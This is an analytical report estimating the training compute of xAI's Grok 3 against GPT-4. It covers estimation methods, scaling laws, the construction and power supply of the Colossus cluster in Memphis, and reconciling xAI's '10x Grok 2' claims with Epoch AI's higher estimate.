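# Grok 3 and Grok 4 as evidence on AI training scale after GPT-4

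## Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released the large language models Grok 3 and Grok 4 in February and July 2025. It trained both on Colossus, its cluster of Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, using far more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, the model that set the standard in March 2023. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, still listed Grok 4's as the largest known. The two models became the main public evidence on how much better a model gets when trained with ten or twenty times more computation than GPT-4. That evidence depends on knowing how much computation each run took, which outsiders have to estimate for most leading models.

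### Stages and units

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much good at working through a long problem. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers expanded this stage much faster than pretraining once they saw how much it improved reasoning.

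Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a run uses across both stages. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Totals are written in scientific notation, so 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. By convention, the total leaves out everything before the final run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that a whole development project, including experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models, uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

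Companies often describe training compute in GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, including any time it spends waiting for data. The H100, the Nvidia chip that made up most of Colossus, can do about three times as much arithmetic in an hour as the older A100 that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The share of that capacity used also varies with the task. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, calculated that eight H100s generating text for a single user from a trillion-parameter model, at 20 tokens a second, would use under 5% of their arithmetic capacity. Handling many requests at once raises that share considerably. But reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, so equal GPU-hours in pretraining and reinforcement learning need not mean equal FLOP.

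### Chips and time, or parameters and tokens

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, speaking in AXRP's episode *37* (2024), called the estimation of training compute "a bit of detective work": which cluster, which chips, for how long. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the formula that this work feeds:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

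A hypothetical training run on 1,000 H100s for 100 days uses 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 8.64 billion chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second, so if the run achieves 40% of that, it uses about 3.5e24 FLOP in total.

Outsiders can often learn chip counts and dates from press releases, building permits and interviews, but they rarely learn utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for memory or for results from other chips, or because something breaks and the run has to go back to its last saved state. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated that if each network link in a cluster of that size lasted five years on average, the first failure would come within about 26 minutes. Epoch AI puts utilisation in large runs typically between 30% and 50%, so assuming 40% usually adds little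 error to a compute estimate.

Guessing the wrong number format throws off an outsider's estimate more than any plausible error in utilisation. A chip can represent each number in the calculation with 16 bits or, more coarsely, with 8, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Patel and Nishball reported that developers were achieving up to 40% utilisation in 16-bit and 35% in 8-bit on trillion-parameter runs. Using the 8-bit figures in the example raises the total from 3.5e24 to 6.0e24 FLOP, although the chips and the days are the same and nobody would expect the model to be 1.7 times as large or as capable. Epoch AI does not correct for format in its database.

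Counting the operations directly avoids both problems. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again, since the algorithm has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's weights and also how it depends on that layer's input, in order to pass the correction back. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token:

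training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

If the imaginary run trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6e24 FLOP, which agrees well with the first method. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the idle parameters do no arithmetic. The factor of 6 also assumes that the model learns from every token it processes, which is true of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some tokens without learning from them, which takes only 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

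Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens when it has both figures. Meta published them for Llama 3.1 405B, which gives an estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly have not published theirs.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither hardware nor model size, outsiders have to estimate training compute from the model's performance. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on held-out models with known compute. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B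 was fairly close, at 2.6e25 FLOP against a true 3.8e25, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute.

Estimates based on benchmark scores are therefore too high for models that perform unusually well for their compute and too low for models that perform poorly. The estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, may be too low. Epoch AI estimated 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's scores. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Even the low end of that range is about twice the benchmark-based estimate.

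Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are imprecise, and they can't show how much extra compute improves performance because they already assume a relationship between the two. Anyone who plots Grok 3 against rivals whose compute was estimated this way will find those rivals near the curve because the method put them there. Epoch AI says to exclude such figures from any analysis of benchmarks against compute. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models, since these raise their scores by using more computation on each answer.

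### The GPT-4 baseline

People usually express the training compute of later models as a multiple of GPT-4's, which is also an estimate because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose it. Epoch AI uses the hardware formula to estimate 2.1e25 FLOP. Patel and Nishball estimate 2.15e25 and describe a run of 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100s. An A100 has a peak of 3.12e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so that cluster would complete 5.1e25 operations in 95 days at that peak rate. Epoch's total implies a utilisation of 41%, which is typical. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) shows that Epoch was still using the same 90 to 100 days in December 2025.

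The other formula gives almost the same result. *GPT-4*, a page on the LifeArchitect website, repeats leaked details from 2023 that put the model at 1.8 trillion total parameters, with about 280 billion active for each token, and its training data at about 13 trillion tokens. Six times the active parameters times the tokens is 2.2e25. The parameter and token counts seem to come from the same leak as the hardware figures, so the match shows that the leak is internally consistent but doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Patel and Wong, who published a detailed account of GPT-4's design in July 2023, said only that they had gathered their information "from many sources".

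Epoch describes the uncertainty in the 2.1e25 FLOP figure for GPT-4 in two different ways. Its list of large models marks the figure "low-precision", while its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate based on secondhand reporting, a kind that it usually rates "speculative", with a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. That interval seems too wide if the leak is roughly right. Some accounts have 25,000 chips instead of 20,000, but with either number, 90 to 100 days of training and utilisation between 30% and 50%, the total stays between 1.5e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the leak is wrong. Even on the narrower range, a later run of exactly 2e26 FLOP could be anywhere from 6 to 14 times GPT-4, so "ten times GPT-4" is only approximate.

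### What a scaling law predicts

Developers spend this much because of scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as its size, its data and its training compute grow. With the other two chosen well, the relationship to compute has roughly this form:

error = E + A × compute^(−b)

Here E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining error above E. The gains are dependable, but each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Developers can also use this pattern to forecast performance. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI says that it accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a thousandth of its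 compute.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest error for that budget. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, describes how the advice on this split changed. Kaplan's results favoured large models, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had about 20 tokens per parameter. The imaginary run above has 60, and many real developers train well past the optimal ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. A compute-optimal model could have reached the same prediction error with less training compute. Two runs with the same FLOP total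 can therefore differ in quality even if their methods and data are equally good.

The scaling law predicts average error over ordinary text, not benchmark scores, which count correct answers to particular questions. Epoch AI fits benchmark scores with S-shaped curves, which are nearly flat while a model can answer almost none of the questions, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. The same tenfold increase in compute can therefore add thirty points on one test and two on another, and both results can be consistent with the same law. Scores follow compute fairly predictably within a single family of models, which share a design and data, but less predictably between families. A law fitted to pretraining also doesn't show how much a model will improve with more reinforcement learning, which trains it to earn reward rather than to predict text.

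### Returns to scale

Returns to scale are the improvement in capability from each multiplication of training compute, other things being equal. Most of the difficulty in measuring them comes from keeping other things equal. A clean test would train a series of models that differ only in compute, with the same architecture, data mixture, training method and balance between parameters and tokens. To measure returns to pretraining, the tester would compare base models or give every model identical reinforcement learning. To measure returns to reinforcement learning, the tester would start several runs of different lengths from a single base model. In both cases, the models would get the same test-time compute, meaning the same amount of reasoning and number of attempts per question, on questions that none of them had seen in training.

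Comparing a company's new model with its old one doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the new model also benefits from a year or more of improvements in data and methods. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. If that is roughly right, a before-and-after comparison that attributes the whole gain to compute overstates the returns by about 50%.

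Leading developers run controlled series of training runs internally, at small scale, and rarely publish them. Outsiders need a public model trained with far more compute than GPT-4, by a developer willing to say how. No such model existed in June 2024, when Patel and Nishball argued that AI seemed to have stagnated since GPT-4 because no one had yet put much more compute into a single model. A year later, in its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated the compute for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from benchmark scores and gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calculated Grok 3's compute from training time and hardware, using statements by xAI and Musk, and labelled the estimate "high-precision". The largest other model with that label was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, at about two and a half times GPT-4's compute.

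The label reflects how much xAI disclosed. If Musk misstated the number of chips or the length of the run, the error carried over into the estimate. Outsiders could at least look at the building that housed the hardware.

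## 2024: Building the Colossus cluster

Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park in southwest Memphis. xAI wanted a far larger cluster than the one it had used for its previous model, Grok 2. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* (Buntz, 2025), a report on xAI's Grok 3 launch livestream, puts the Grok 2 cluster at 8,000 GPUs, while *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) gives about 15,000. Contractors quoted 18 to 24 months for a new building, so Musk's team took over an empty one.

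### From an empty factory to 100,000 chips

xAI says that it built the first phase in 122 days. Those days ended at the start of September 2024, so they began in early May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, has construction starting slightly earlier, on 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site.

On 22 July Musk posted that training had started at about 4:20 that morning, "with 100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) reproduces the post. A fabric is the network that connects the servers, and RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets one server read and write another's memory without going through the main processors.

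The site almost certainly couldn't yet power 100,000 chips, although a reader could easily take the post to mean that this many were already training. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, puts the site's supply in July 2024 at 8 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network equipment, draw 139 MW, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 chips, and the 15 MW that xAI mentioned at the Grok 3 launch would run about 11,000. Generators may have supplied some additional power. Epoch AI puts the number of working chips at 25,000 by 11 August.

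On 2 September, Musk posted that xAI had brought its "100k H100 training cluster online" over the weekend. In an October press release, NVIDIA (2024) repeated the 122-day figure and added that training started only 19 days after the first rack arrived. If NVIDIA meant the training that Musk announced on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July. xAI would then have spent the first two months on the building and the last two installing chips in it.

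"Online" could mean several things, and people in the industry doubted that xAI had enough power or the networking skill to run 100,000 chips at once. Later in September, people with knowledge of the project told Semafor that all 100,000 had run at the same time that week. By their account, the cluster reached full operation about three weeks after the date Musk gave. In three weeks, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation complete about 7e25 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train GPT-4.

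The Information reported that employees of a rival data centre company flew over the factory in a propeller plane to photograph it. Aerial photos show chillers, substations and generators, which limit how many chips a site can run, but not how many chips are switched on or whether they are all working on one model.

### Joining the chips into one system

In a large training run, groups of chips each process a different share of the text and calculate how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes before any of them starts the next step, and they repeat this process for months. Chips with slow connections delay all the others, and any that aren't connected to the rest can't take part in the run.

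*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) gives the most detailed public description of the hardware. Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the article, and Musk's team approved the visit. Each server holds eight H100s, and each rack holds eight servers, or 64 chips. xAI arranged the racks in groups of eight, or 512 chips, and spread these groups over four halls of about 25,000 chips each. Each server has nine network links of 400 gigabits per second, one for each GPU and a ninth that connects the server's main processors to a separate network.

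The GPU network is a tree with three tiers of switches. The lowest tier connects nearby servers into groups, and the upper two connect the groups. Many supercomputers use a specialised technology called InfiniBand, but xAI used a version of Ethernet, the standard that ordinary office networks use. On standard Ethernet, large transfers often end up on the same link and slow each other down. NVIDIA, which sold xAI the equipment, says that its version maintained 95% data throughput while Colossus was training Grok, against 60% for standard Ethernet. The 95% figure describes how well the network carried data and doesn't directly measure utilisation, which is far lower on any large run.

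A training run also needs storage for its text and its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from which it restarts after a failure. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the total storage as more than 500,000 terabytes. Kennedy saw mostly flash drives, which use less power than hard disks and deliver data faster.

Cooling took up much of the building work. Liquid flows through metal blocks on top of the chips and carries the heat to a unit at the bottom of each rack, which passes it to the building's water pipes. Radiators in the rack doors remove the heat that the liquid doesn't, and chillers outside cool the water before it recirculates. According to Buntz, xAI rented a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States to get started.

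Building the cluster in a few months caused many faults. Buntz lists mismatched server firmware, tangled network cabling and cosmic rays that flipped single bits in memory. Jimmy Ba, a senior researcher at xAI, warned at the launch that one flipped transistor could disrupt a training run on 100,000 GPUs.

Some doubt that xAI could use all four halls for one training run. Lockwood repeats rumours that the halls "are not designed to run as a single system", but doesn't say where the rumours came from. Musk's phrase "a single RDMA fabric" and NVIDIA's description of a three-tier network carrying the training of an "extremely large" Grok model both contradict the rumours, though both companies had an interest in making the cluster sound impressive. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which had less of an interest, took the same view a year later. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and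 Zhou (2025) called the expanded site the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres.

None of these sources gives the bandwidth between the halls, and the rumour could be partly right. xAI could have built links with less bandwidth between halls than within them, and arranged the run so that most traffic stayed inside each hall and only the combined corrections crossed over. The cluster would still work as one training system, but more slowly. It seems more likely than not that Grok 3's pretraining used all four halls, but the public evidence consists of short statements, mostly from the companies that built the cluster.

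### Power

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, supplies the factory with electricity bought from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* describes the arrangement in 2024. xAI had asked for 150 MW. It would begin with the substation Electrolux had used, which MLGW planned to upgrade to 50 MW. The local television station WREG reported that the upgrade was planned for completion by 1 August. To get the other 100 MW, xAI needed a better transmission line, a new substation, approval from TVA's board and an agreement to cut its consumption when the grid was short of power.

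TVA's board approved the 150 MW in November 2024, according to Smart Energy International's *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power* (2024), but MLGW was still working on the substation and the line in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) reported that xAI was connected to the full 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation.

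During Grok 3's pretraining, the grid apparently supplied no more than 50 MW, enough to run about 36,000 H100s with nothing left for cooling. If all 100,000 were running, as Semafor's sources said, most of the electricity must have come from the gas turbines that xAI had parked at the site and connected to an existing gas main. By September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 240 MW of turbines there.

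Residents and environmental groups objected that the turbines added pollution to an area whose air already failed federal standards. Before the turbines became the main issue, the *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024) had argued that TVA must complete an environmental review before supplying 150 MW, enough for 100,000 homes. xAI obtained a permit for turbines in July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it. According to the data provider Cleanview, the center joined the NAACP and Earthjustice in an April 2026 lawsuit over the turbines that power xAI's second Memphis cluster.

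Training also strains a power supply because the site's demand jumps and drops within milliseconds, as thousands of chips calculate at once and then pause together to exchange results. Kennedy reports that xAI put container-sized batteries called Tesla Megapacks between the supply and the servers to absorb these swings. The batteries made the cluster more reliable, but they generate no electricity, so they did not increase the number of chips that xAI could run for months at a time.

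### The second 100,000

When Musk announced the first 100,000 chips in September 2024, he said Colossus would double to 200,000 "in a few months", including 50,000 H200s, a later version of the H100. Hetzner described the H200 as roughly twice as powerful, but Epoch AI counts one H200 as one H100 because their peak arithmetic speed is the same. The H200's advantage is memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, which helps more with generating text than with pretraining.

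xAI says that the doubling took 92 days. Counted from 2 September, that would put all 200,000 chips in place by 3 December. But xAI's own timeline has the cluster reaching full size in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The two phases add up to only 214 days, so about two months are missing, and the likeliest explanation is that the 92 days began in early November. NVIDIA described the expansion as under way on 28 October, which roughly fits.

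Grok 3 finished pretraining in early January 2025, according to Teslarati's summary of the launch. By xAI's timeline, the expansion was still about a month from completion. Some of the new chips may have been working by then, and a developer can add chips mid-run by stopping the run, redistributing the model and restarting from a checkpoint. But power was a problem, because when pretraining ended, MLGW had not finished connecting the first 150 MW and xAI's request for a second 150 MW was under initial review.

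Even if xAI had finished on the earlier date, 3 December, and moved all the new chips into Grok 3's pretraining run that day, they would have contributed for only about a month and added roughly 1.1e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) gave the number of chips used for training as 100,000. Launch coverage often mentioned the cluster's 200,000 chips alongside the new model, which made it easy to assume that xAI had used all of them.

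According to Epoch AI, 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s were online by 17 February 2025, the date Grok 3 launched. It cites xAI's statement that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", which doesn't make clear whether any single job was that large. On 22 July 2025 Musk posted that 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, were operational for training Grok "in a single supercluster". In the same post, reproduced by LatestLY, he said that outside cloud companies were handling the work of answering users. Epoch AI counts each GB200, a next-generation Nvidia chip, as about two and a half H100s. On that basis, this last addition raised the site's capacity from 200,000 to 276,000 H100 equivalents in the month when xAI released Grok 4.

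The timeline below separates chips that xAI had announced from chips that it could power and chips that were actually running.

| Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Announced; training begins on an unknown, probably small, share of them |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100s | Working, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Installed and "online", according to Musk |
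| Late September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | All running at the same time, according to Semafor's sources |
| Early January 2025 | 100,000 H100s and an unknown part of the expansion | Grok 3's pretraining ends |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | Online, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 22 July 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s, 30,000 GB200s | Operational for training, according to Musk |

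Installed chips can also become temporarily unusable. In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents, after satellite images showed that xAI had removed some chillers while it was still building new cooling towers and connecting a third substation. Nobody had reported xAI removing 67,000 chips from the building, and Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November.

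Among the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus was the largest by computing capacity from September 2024 until June 2025, when Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it. xAI therefore had the largest known site throughout Grok 3's training and for most of the time between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### What the cluster could compute

The hardware formula turns these chip counts into an amount of training compute. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second:

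100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1e26 FLOP

That is about 15 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. It corresponds to 216 million GPU-hours, the unit xAI used to describe Grok 3's training. Ninety days is a reasonable assumption because Semafor's date for full operation leaves a little over 100 days before pretraining ended, and a new cluster loses some of its time to faults. If xAI had all 100,000 chips training from 2 September, it had about 125 days, enough for 4.3e26 FLOP.

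The other assumptions matter at least as much as the length. Every row of this table keeps the length at 90 days. Each row after the first changes one other assumption, except the 8-bit row, which changes both the number format and the utilisation.

| Assumption | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 3.1e26 | 15 |
| Utilisation of 30% | 2.3e26 | 11 |
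| Utilisation of 50% | 3.9e26 | 19 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation | 5.4e26 | 26 |
| Only one hall of 25,000 chips | 7.8e25 | 4 |

If the rumour about separate halls meant that xAI could use only one hall per training run, Grok 3's pretraining would have been four times the scale of GPT-4's. This is by far the largest downward change in the table, and also the least likely.

A later report by The Information casts some doubt on the 40% utilisation figure. It found that xAI was getting unusually little work out of its chips, by then around half a million. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives the utilisation as 11%, against 43% to 46% at Meta and Google. At 11%, 100,000 H100s would complete only 8.6e25 FLOP in 90 days. But 11% is probably much too low for Grok 3, because a fleet-wide average includes chips that sit idle while researchers study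 one experiment and plan the next, and a long pretraining run has few such gaps. The low average still suggests that xAI's software was less efficient than its rivals', in which case 30% may be a safer guess than 40%.

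## February 2025: How much compute went into Grok 3

xAI did not publish Grok 3's training compute in FLOP, or the active parameter and token counts that would let outsiders calculate it. It compared the model with earlier ones instead, and Musk and his staff gave different multiples. The most specific of these, ten times Grok 2, gives about 3e26 FLOP, or 14 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 4.6e26, or 22 times. Both figures describe the same run on the same chips, so at least one of them makes a wrong assumption about how long the chips ran or how much arithmetic they did.

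### Ten times what?

Musk made the clearest statement in January 2025, about six weeks before the launch. He wrote, "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2," in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. He specified both the training stage and the baseline, which xAI mostly left out of its later statements.

In September 2024 Musk posted that Grok 3 was training with "10X, soon 20X" the compute of Grok 2. xAI was planning to double Colossus from 100,000 chips to 200,000, so he may have been describing the size of the cluster. By January 2025 he was again saying 10X. That fits the construction timeline, because the second 100,000 chips arrived too late to do much of Grok 3's pretraining.

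At the launch livestream on 17 February, xAI's researchers gave a range instead of a single multiple, saying that they had trained Grok 3 with 10 to 15 times more compute than Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, understood the same remarks as a comparison of supercomputers. He reported that Colossus was ten times more powerful than xAI's previous supercomputer, and that Musk put the real value closer to 15. These claims differ because total compute also depends on how long a cluster runs. A cluster that is 15 times as powerful but runs for two-thirds as long completes only ten times as much computation.

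Musk probably got his figure of 15 by comparing numbers of chips, in which case it leaves out how long each run lasted. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a loose retelling of the livestream, an engineer recalls that xAI could barely keep 8,000 chips running while it trained Grok 2, and Musk replies that this amounted to about 6,500 effective ones. The first 100,000 chips in Colossus are 12.5 times as many as 8,000 and 15.4 times as many as 6,500.

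Two days later xAI changed the baseline. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the written announcement, the company said that it had trained Grok 3 with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", and did not name the models. Epoch AI has estimates for the likely candidates:

| Possible baseline | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Ten times that |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e26 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0e25 | 3.0e26 |
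| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 3.6e26 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 3.8e26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 3.8e26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 5.0e26 |

Only the Llama figure comes from parameter and token counts that the developer published. For most of the others, xAI would have been guessing like everyone else, so the announcement was probably a looser version of Musk's comparison with Grok 2. The announcement's claim can't apply to every strong model of the time, because xAI's own benchmark table includes DeepSeek-V3. According to Buntz, DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and his figure for Grok 3 is about 70 times that.

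In its written announcement, xAI said that it was "preparing to train even larger models" on its 200,000-GPU cluster. This wording suggests that Grok 3 was not trained on the full cluster.

### Grok 2 as a baseline

Turning "ten times Grok 2" into a FLOP figure for Grok 3 requires an estimate of Grok 2's compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.0e25 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. A chart that xAI showed at the launch also placed Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4. Multiplying Epoch's estimate by ten gives 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3.

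The two reported sizes of Grok 2's cluster, about 15,000 H100s in Fortune (2024) and 8,000 at the livestream, are consistent with that estimate but don't confirm it. At 40% utilisation, 3.0e25 FLOP would take 58 days on 15,000 H100s, 109 days on 8,000, and 134 days on Musk's 6,500 effective chips. Developers commonly train models for any of these lengths of time.

Without Epoch's figure, Grok 2's training compute could be anywhere from 1.3e25 FLOP (60 days on 6,500 chips) to 6.2e25 FLOP (120 days on 15,000 chips). Ten times that is 1.3e26 to 6.2e26 FLOP. Each end of the range combines two extreme assumptions, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle, but the multiple alone isn't enough to distinguish 3e26 from 4.6e26.

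Buntz reported at the launch that xAI planned to release Grok 2's weights, and the company later did. Outsiders can use the weights and the model's design to work out how many parameters are active for each token, but not how many tokens the model was trained on. Training compute is proportional to both, so they still have to estimate Grok 2's total from its hardware. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 3.0e25 FLOP corresponds to 50 trillion training tokens, while training on 15 trillion would take only 9e24 FLOP.

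### The 200 million GPU-hours

Many accounts of Grok 3 attribute a more concrete figure to xAI, 200 million GPU-hours. Its origin is unclear. Buntz wrote on 18 February that Grok 3 had "reportedly" consumed around that amount, but did not say who had reported it. The only source he credits in the passage is Wikipedia, apparently for the GPU-hours of the other models he lists. The Indian technology site Smartprix attributes the figure to xAI in its article on the launch, *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours*. It adds that xAI claimed this was ten times the hours used for Grok 2.

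Neither article quotes anyone at xAI giving the number. It is also missing from the written announcement and from SiliconANGLE's and Business Today's accounts of the livestream. Someone at xAI may well have given it in an interview or a post, but the only sources found are press reports, and the earliest dated one is Buntz's article.

A journalist without inside knowledge could also have calculated the figure of 200 million GPU-hours. A hundred thousand chips running for 2,000 hours, or 83 days, use exactly that many, so someone who knew the size of the cluster and had heard that pretraining took about three months could have multiplied the two and rounded. If so, the figure is not separate evidence for a three-month run, because it was calculated from that length.

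Smartprix's tenfold comparison has the same weakness. It implies 20 million GPU-hours for Grok 2, or 104 days on 8,000 chips, which comes to 2.9e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is very close to Epoch's 3.0e25, but the match is weaker evidence because it is unclear whether the two figures are independent.

Still, xAI could have done the run, since the full cluster was apparently running for a little over 100 days before pretraining ended. The run would have cost about $400 million at the rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour that Epoch AI uses in its cost estimate for Grok 4.

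The power supply gives another check. Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's electricity use assumes that an H100 draws up to 700 watts, other equipment raises this by a factor of 2.03, cooling and power conversion add 20%, and average demand is three-quarters of the peak. That comes to about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour. By the same method, 200 million H100-hours would take about 256 gigawatt-hours, an average of 128 MW over 83 days. The grid's 50 MW would have covered less than half of that, and gas turbines would have supplied the rest.

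Nobody has published how much power the turbines produced that autumn. If they produced none and the grid delivered its full 50 MW from 2 September until early January, xAI could have run about 117 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.7e26 FLOP, eight times GPT-4's training compute. The real total should be higher, because the turbines were there to make up for a lack of grid power.

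### From hours to operations

The lower estimate comes from multiplying 200 million GPU-hours (7.2e11 chip-seconds) by 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput. The result, 2.9e26 FLOP, agrees with ten times Grok 2's training compute.

We can check the 40% utilisation assumption against Llama 3.1 405B, which Buntz also lists. He gives about 31 million H100-hours for that model, and Epoch estimates its compute at 3.8e25 FLOP without assuming a utilisation rate. These figures imply that Meta's chips averaged 3.4e14 FLOP per second, or 34% of their peak, presumably including any time lost to failures and restarts. At the same rate, xAI's 200 million hours would have produced about 2.5e26 FLOP, or 12 times GPT-4's compute.

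xAI might have done better than Meta, but there is no obvious reason to assume so. Colossus was new and had many faults, and the model was probably a mixture of experts, a design that requires chips to exchange more data because each token has to reach the right sub-networks.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate is higher

Epoch's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP would require each chip to average 6.4e14 FLOP per second over 200 million GPU-hours. That is about 65% of the 16-bit peak, well above the 30% to 50% that Epoch gives as typical for large runs. Epoch's list of large models explains the estimate only in general terms, but Epoch must have assumed more hours, faster arithmetic, or both.

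| How the run could reach 4.6e26 FLOP | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 200 million GPU-hours in 16-bit arithmetic | 65% utilisation |
| 200 million GPU-hours in 8-bit arithmetic | 32% utilisation |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation | About 320 million GPU-hours, or 133 days on 100,000 H100s |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation | About 256 million GPU-hours, or 106 days on 100,000 H100s |

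A 133-day run would have been slightly too long, since at most about 125 days were available. Some chips from the expansion could have made up the difference if xAI had been able to install and power them by December. A 106-day run would fit, but only if the cluster sustained 50% utilisation, which is near the top of the usual range, and lost almost no time from the day it first ran at full size.

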